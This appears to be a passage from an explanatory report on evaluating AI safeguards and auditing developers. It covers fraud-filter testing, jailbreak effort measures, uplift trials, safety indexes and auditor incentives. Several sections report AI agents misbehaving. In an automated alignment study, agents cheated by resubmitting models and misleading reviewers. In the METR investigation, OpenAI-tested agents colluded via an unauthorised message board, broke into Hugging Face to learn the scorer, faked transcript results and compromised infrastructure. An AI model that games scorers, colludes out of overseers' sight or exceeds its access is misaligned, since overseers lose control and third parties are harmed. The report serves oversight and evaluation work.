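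The drawback is that nobody knows whether two locally written sets are equally hard. If country B's writers are more devious than country A's, the app will look less safe in country B. As a compromise, the Hindi team adapted the shared tasks, replacing M-Pesa with Airtel Money, an Indian service, and some references to international bank account numbers with India's payment system. This made the tasks more realistic, but the team acknowledged that the substitutes weren't always exact equivalents.

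Country A and country B would probably do best to use both translated and locally written tasks. Each could write 75 tasks and translate the other's 75, with a local editor adapting names, banks and laws. If the agent does worse in country B's language on both sets, the language is the likely reason. If it does worse on country B's tasks in both languages, those tasks are probably harder. The institutes could compare results on all 150 tasks, and country B's regulator could look separately at the 75 written for its own banks.

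## Measuring what a safeguard changes

Suppose the two institutes do all this and find that the app handles attempted fraud equally well in both countries. Country A's minister wants to know whether to make every chatbot company install a fraud filter like the app's. She can't tell from the app's pass rate, because other things besides the filter affect it.

### The same system with and without the safeguard

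A safeguard's effect is the difference in harmful results between two systems that are identical except that only one has the safeguard. If *h*₀ is the share of requests that end in a harmful result without it, and *h*₁ is the share with it, then

absolute reduction = *h*₀ − *h*₁

relative reduction = (*h*₀ − *h*₁)/*h*₀.

In the earlier example, the filter blocked 950 of 1,000 fraud requests, but the model refused 930 of the same 1,000 with the filter off. So *h*₀ is 7%. Suppose 20 requests get a harmful answer with the filter on, which makes *h*₁ 2%. The absolute reduction is then 5 percentage points and the relative reduction is 71%. If the model never refused, the same filter would give an absolute reduction of 95 points. The minister's rule would therefore do far more good at companies whose models have weak refusal training.

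The filter also causes the app to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the app refuses 1% of these without the filter and 4% with it. Because fraud is rare, the extra refusals can far outnumber the harmful answers prevented. If one real request in 1,000 is an attempt at fraud, a million requests include 1,000 attempts. The filter prevents 50 harmful answers and refuses about 30,000 more legitimate requests, or 600 for every harmful answer prevented. That ratio might be acceptable for a filter against biological weapons, but it probably isn't for one against clumsy scam letters.

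An outside evaluator therefore needs both versions of the app. Testing only the protected version gives the 2%, which could also come from a model that refuses without the filter or can't write a convincing letter. The two tests have to be identical except for the filter, with the same model version, hidden instructions, requests and judge. If the company updated the model between tests, the evaluator might credit the filter with the effect of better refusal training.

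If the company won't provide that version, evaluators can compare the protected system with a similar model that has no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes testers who got past the safeguards of leading systems and extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable unprotected model. The safeguards therefore did little to reduce the accuracy of the answers an attacker could get after bypassing them. This comparison is weaker than switching off one safeguard in the same system, because two models always differ in other ways.

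*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also considers the harm that would occur in a third situation, without the AI system. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The method first estimates how many people would cause harm with an unprotected assistant, given the time it would take them. It then uses safeguard test results to estimate how much time the safeguards add and how much harm remains. Suppose scammers would cheat 100 people a month with no chatbot, 180 with an unprotected one and 110 with a protected one. The safeguards prevent 70 cases a month, but the chatbot still adds 10. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product needs the figure of 10, although the company would probably quote the 70. Both figures depend on a guess about how much time scammers are willing to spend, which is hard to check.

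### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Evaluators sometimes find no failures. Suppose they send 300 fraud requests to the protected app and none gets a harmful answer. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out 0.5%. If scammers send the app 100,000 requests a year, a 0.5% failure rate would give them 500 usable letters.

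After *n* clean trials, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. Evaluators would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if many of the requests are near copies of one another. If the 300 requests are really 30 requests, each with ten trivial rewordings, the limit could be as high as 9.5%. It is also higher if the judge model misses failures. If the judge recognises only half of them, as happened with some of the Japanese answers in the institutes' joint exercise, 300 clean results give a limit of about 2%.

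Even a correct limit covers only requests drawn in the same way as the 300. Attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it, rather than choosing requests at random. An app could pass all 300 trials and still fail almost every time once somebody finds the right trick.

### Attackers who adapt

By late 2025, AISI had found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. Counting the systems it could break would therefore have shown no progress, so AISI also recorded how long each attack took its testers.

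The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one's, about 40 times as much effort. This is progress, but the comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were much easier to bypass, and that basic attacks still worked on some very recent systems. Open-weight models were particularly hard to protect because users can switch off the safeguards or remove them through further training.

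Expert hours are an imperfect measure of protection, though. A novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop the same attack, but might need only minutes to copy one that an expert had published. Automation could also reduce the time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

When testers fail to get past a safeguard, they should report how long they tried, how skilled they were and what access they had. A team that gives up after 40 hours has shown only that it needed more than 40 hours.

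AISI has also tested monitors, which watch what AI agents do and raise an alarm. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. In a case study it published in November, AISI warns that how evaluators choose attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. The same problem would affect the fraud filter if the testers chose only attacks they expected it to detect.

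Safeguard results also go out of date as attackers learn. The UK AI Security Institute recommended in February 2025 that developers reassess their safeguards regularly and share their reasoning with third parties who can criticise it.

### Why two filters may be no better than one

Companies often respond to these weaknesses by adding layers. Suppose the app has two filters and each misses 10% of fraud requests. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of requests get past both. The correct formula is

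P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

The last term is 10% only if the filters fail independently. If they fail on exactly the same requests, it is 100%, and the second filter contributes nothing. The combined miss rate is then 10%. (If the filters never fail on the same request, it is zero, so the two individual rates alone leave anything from 0% to 10% possible.)

Filters tend to fail together because some requests are harder for all of them. Suppose 90% of the test requests are blunt and 10% are subtle, and each of two filters misses 2% of the blunt ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Each filter's overall miss rate is 10%, as before. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, both miss 0.04% of the blunt requests and 67% of the subtle ones. Together they miss 6.8% of all requests, almost seven times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall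 miss rates. Scammers who learn to send only subtle requests will get past both filters about two times in three.

Romance-baiting conversations are a real example. Three different safety filters detected none of them, so combining all three would have added no protection.

Evaluators can measure the overlap by testing four versions of the app: one with neither filter, one with only filter A, one with only filter B, and one with both. Suppose 500 of 1,000 requests get a harmful answer with neither filter, 50 with filter A, 50 with filter B, and 45 with both. Filter A prevents 450 harmful answers if it is the only filter, but just 5 if filter B is already there. A company could truthfully advertise either number, but which one is relevant to the minister depends on what companies have already installed.

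### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Even a perfect measurement of a model's harmful answers doesn't show what people manage to do with them. If a model without safeguards gives people little practical help in causing harm, adding a safeguard prevents little harm. Researchers can use an uplift study to measure how much the model helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked on a series of tasks in a physical laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in, and the researchers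 had registered the main outcome in advance.

That outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters, and also with AI raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without it, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With so few people finishing, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

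The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. This is moderate evidence of a modest benefit. However, the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

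Studies of written plans have found larger effects. In a study by AISI, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible experimental plan, compared with people who used only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a good plan is only part of the work. In that trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth.

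AISI also says that in its internal laboratory studies, the novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link on one of their tasks and found none. Neither comparison is strong evidence about whether using the model more affects success, since people who use it more may also be more persistent or better at the work.

The trial is a poor guide to current risk. Most of its AI models dated from the first half of 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Newer models are much more capable, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised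 publication, though the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

To measure the effect of safeguards, a trial would need another group using the same models with the safeguards on. The effect would be the difference between the two AI groups. The trial would also need many more people, with about 430 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from 10% to 5%.

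### Automated researchers that retrain models

A company can't switch off refusal training, because it is part of the network. To measure its effect, evaluators need to compare the network before and after the training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes this comparison for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Anthropic published the study in August 2026, and AI agents running on its Claude Opus 4.8 model did most of the research.

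For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, retrained a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. It then used the scores to look for a better method. The agents knew which benchmarks the evaluator used but never saw the test questions, and another AI model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

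The baseline was the same small model before the retraining. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how far the new method closed the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. If the score is the share of safe answers, this equals the relative reduction in harmful answers. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 53%.

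Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The agents had worked directly towards these scores, so tests they didn't know about are more convincing evidence. On a hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. The retrained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used.

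For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would overstate that method's true performance by about 8 points on average.

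Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look larger still. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans closing 20%. The human figure is the average of six proposals, while the agents' figure is the average of runs that each kept the best of many attempts. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the human results as a direct comparison, and suggest that people could refine methods the agents find.

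Anthropic says that the fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The paper's appendix doesn't fully support this. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions was clearly below the baseline. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but if the training had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,024. The true chance is higher because the tests shared questions and some of the models. Detecting a drop of 3 points would require about 16 times as many questions.

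The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format or misled the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the monitor was also Opus 4.8, and the count excludes any cheating it missed.

Anthropic released the code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat much of this work. They should retrain the same open-weight models with the winning methods several times and compare them with the untrained versions. They should also write new hidden tests, preferably in other languages, and use another developer's models as auditor and judge, since Petri used Claude for both. Larger tests of general ability and a count of harmless requests refused would show whether the methods make the models less useful, and by how much. The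 capability check in the main experiments didn't count those refusals. A fairer comparison with people would let the human researchers revise their ideas.

Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the safety score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Only Anthropic has the early version, so outsiders can't check its improvement.

The study doesn't show that agents can do safety research in general. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on those tasks could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither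 people nor agents notice. Benchmarks reduce this risk for well-understood failures but help little with failures that nobody can yet measure.

### Do safety scores just measure ability?

Another objection is that a higher safety score may only mean that the model is generally more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on several dozen language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They checked whether models with higher capability scores also scored higher on safety benchmarks.

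Scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general capability. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve both scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing". But the correlation was −66.8% for sycophancy, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, between −37.3% and 33.2%.

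The objection therefore holds for some benchmarks but not others, so evaluators have to check each one. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a test good, since a test scored by coin tosses would also have one.

The objection has less force when evaluators compare one model with and without a safeguard. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Ren and colleagues found that it mostly tracked accuracy across different language models, with a correlation of 95.5%, but they note that it may still isolate the effect of a technique applied to a single model. In Chen and colleagues' study, scores for knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed level or rose slightly, while the ability to follow instructions fell. A broad rise in ability is therefore unlikely to explain the large safety gains.

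The models that Ren and colleagues studied are now old, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more recently compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. These models date from 2025 at the latest, and resisting attacks is a different ability from answering questions about ethics, so the finding doesn't overturn the 2024 correlations. But it suggests that the company can't count on its next model being harder to misuse just because it is more capable. The new model could be easier to misuse in country B if it understands the local language better than the filter does.

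## Auditing and grading a developer's safety programme

The company in the fraud example says it would notice if its next model became easier to misuse in country B. Its published policy requires staff to test every new model in both countries' languages, and a safety manager can hold back any release that fails. An outsider has to examine the organisation to find out whether it follows this policy.

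In an *audit*, an outsider gets private access to a company's records, staff and systems and checks them against set criteria. Reviewers can instead grade a company on what it has published and anything else it volunteers. Grading is cheap enough to cover a whole industry, but the reviewers see mostly what the company chooses to show them.

### From a written policy to a held release

An auditor first sets the criteria for judging the programme. She might take the company's own rule that the filter must block 90% of fraud attempts in each language, then add whatever the law and good industry practice require. If she used only the company's rules, a company with easy rules would look better than one with strict rules.

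The auditor then collects test reports, release checklists, minutes and incident records, and interviews staff separately because their accounts may differ. For example, a manager may say that nothing ships without her signature, while an engineer remembers two launches that went ahead when the manager was on holiday. The auditor also tests the controls by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the tested model is the one customers get.

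Next she follows individual past releases from the test result to the launch. Suppose staff skipped the country B test before a fifth of all releases. If the auditor picks ten releases at random from a long list, she has about an 11% chance of missing every skipped test (0.8¹⁰). With 20 releases the chance falls to about 1%. These calculations no longer apply if the company picks the releases. A manager who has never held back a release may never have needed to, but if three models failed the test and all three launched on schedule, the manager has no real power to hold releases back.

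An audit report should state the criteria, the evidence and the exceptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies get a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. It also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

### Sound parts and a risky whole

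An auditor can be right about what she examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens, all of which could affect the fraud filter. The auditor might examine the app but miss a version that the company sells to a bank without the filter. The company might change the filter's settings a week after she leaves. A model that refuses to write a scam may still write its harmless-looking parts in separate conversations. And if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded server, they can run it without the filter. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

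Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. Their cost figures are their own loose estimates.

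| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | What they can't rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, including some internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
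| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights; computing records; any process or decision, as it happens | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

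The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusions rather than how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might report that in three weeks they found no way to get a usable scam letter in country B's language. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and could report that the company ran the tests it described and followed its release rule for this model. Neither audit would reveal that a company was hiding a second model. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, and AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

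In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments didn't reach it because they used only public documents and products. Developers who gave assessors private access could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published, under contracts the public rarely saw. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, and they gave 2027 as the earliest possible date for both.

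Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would benefit from a larger market for audits. Their experience also makes these authors better placed than most to judge what is practical.

AAL-1 findings go out of date especially fast. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring daily changes automatically. If the company loosened the fraud filter, its certificate would then lapse before the next audit.

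### When developers want outside help

Developers have a narrower role in mind for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that helped to fund the biology trial, sets aside wider auditing in its report on third-party assessments and describes three uses for outside assessors.

One use of outside assessors is to confirm the company's own work. They can repeat its tests, check whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the evidence supports the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that each method has weaknesses. Repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical model and full records, which are often hard to get. A review of the test design won't catch mistakes made while running it. A review of documents shows how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in practice.

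Assessors can also use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to check whether a safety claim is robust. They may find risks that the company never thought to test for, although the results depend heavily on the assessors' skill.

The remaining use is to supply expertise the company lacks. If the company hires a linguist from country B to write fraud requests, its tests will improve, but her work becomes part of the company's own evaluation.

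The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that fuller testing is more useful near one. This would save money and scarce expert time. However, the company usually decides how far the model is from the threshold, and an outsider might want to check that decision.

Brundage and colleagues also disagree with the Forum about access. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want them to have deep access under strict security. The developers' worry about leaks is reasonable, but an auditor who sees only what she asks for won't find a problem she didn't know to ask about. Deep access therefore seems easier to justify for an audit of a whole company than for a test of one model.

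### Nine companies, 37 indicators and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July, is probably the best-known attempt to grade developers from the outside. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Its sources were public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey sent to each company.

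The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The indicators include whether outsiders tested a model before release, how well it did on safety benchmarks, and whether staff can safely report concerns. Seven academics and policy experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain results.

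| Company | Country | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
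| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, since the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. But the top four companies are all American, and the American companies average about 1.8, compared with about 0.7 for the Chinese ones. Mistral came last even though the EU has some of the strictest AI rules, but one company is too little evidence to judge those rules.

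Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. Reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using a model widely before outside testers had finished their work. An auditor would want to know what happened in that period, because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses it.

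### What the grades measure

The index makes one direct comparison between policy and conduct, in its whistleblowing indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. For example, Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it.

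Reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause development, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A company's published safety framework is therefore poor evidence of what it will do under pressure a year later.

Published policies are still useful. The companies with the most detailed frameworks also tended to document more testing, and a written promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Nine companies are too few to measure how well policy predicts conduct, and the evidence of misconduct is uneven. A company with a working complaints channel may record more complaints than one where people are afraid to speak. Reviewers disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had neither a clear policy nor any reported retaliation.

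Nobody outside the institute can calculate how often the reviewers agreed, because it keeps individual grades confidential. If two reviewers give a company a B (3.0) and two give it an F (0), the average is 1.5. Four reviewers who all gave it about a D+ would produce nearly the same average. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so two of them could agree on every fact and still give different grades. Confidentiality may help them grade frankly, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

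Without that spread, small differences in score, such as Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud, mean little. OpenAI has a C in the results table and a C+ in the accompanying text because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

Companies that disclose less probably get lower grades than their practices deserve. The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more practices to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI skipped the survey after answering the previous one, and its grade fell from D to F. Reviewers also cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children, so it's impossible to tell how much skipping the survey lowered its grade.

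Chinese companies face a particular version of this problem because they file much of their safety paperwork with regulators instead of publishing it. They work under binding national rules, such as those requiring security assessments before launch, while American companies more often publish voluntary commitments. The institute sensibly gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce the bias, but the summary can't show what an individual company did.

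The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor safety, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. Its grades offer less assurance on that point than even an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditors test a system themselves. It seems fair to mark a company down for secrecy, since the public can't rely on safeguards it can't see. But country B's regulator shouldn't read DeepSeek's F as proof that its models are more dangerous than Meta's.

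### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders sometimes get much better evidence after a serious incident than from a survey. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, work at its offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed in advance, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide their actions.

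The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

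Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task, so they didn't need the attack to find the strings. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check. Some agents also learned to fake command results in their own transcripts. The researchers found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

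Auditors could copy how the researchers checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, including some they already had. The researchers then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

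However, OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed questions left out much of what an auditor would want to know. OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR didn't investigate either, and it didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore tells readers much more about the agents than about the safety programme that failed to stop them.

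The researchers also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review in six days, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but can't rule it out.

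OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. It stands by its conclusions but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

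A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence enjoyed by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The comparison is reasonable, because an airline can't tell the Board which dates to examine. But the published report is hardly flattering to OpenAI, and it contains far more than outsiders could have learned from a public statement.

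METR wants later investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, even if nobody asks her to lie. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

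Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a certified firm, which they hired and paid themselves. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $500), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest got four changes together. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the second group, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

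Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that plants met the pollution standard 29% of the time, often with readings just below the limit. The changes cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives explain the result better than their honesty does. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

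The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat visits. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

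An AI company that can choose its auditor has the same conflict of interest as a textile plant, because it has a reason to choose a relaxed auditor over a strict one. A very low price may also be a useful warning sign. If a proper AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, a regulator should be suspicious of one that costs $30,000.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI audits. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second team can similarly check an AI auditor's tests by repeating a fifth of them on the same model version, but two honest auditors may still disagree about whether managers take safety seriously. Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three qualify,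 a company still has a one-in-three chance of being assigned the auditor it prefers.

Paying auditors centrally wouldn't remove every source of pressure on them. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but METR still depended on the company for access, so a regulator would have to guarantee auditors' access as well as their pay. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties at every level, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay. They also propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

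Some governments have begun to require audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires them to be independent, but the reviewers of the AI Safety Index cautioned that such laws will matter only if authorities enforce them rigorously. Gujarat's old system shows how an audit requirement can fail. The state certified its auditors, limited how many years they could work for the same plant, and could close a plant that filed no report. Yet around three in ten plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them. If an AI audit law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and nobody repeats any of the tests, regulators could get equally unreliable reports.

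## Attributing effects to laws and national programmes

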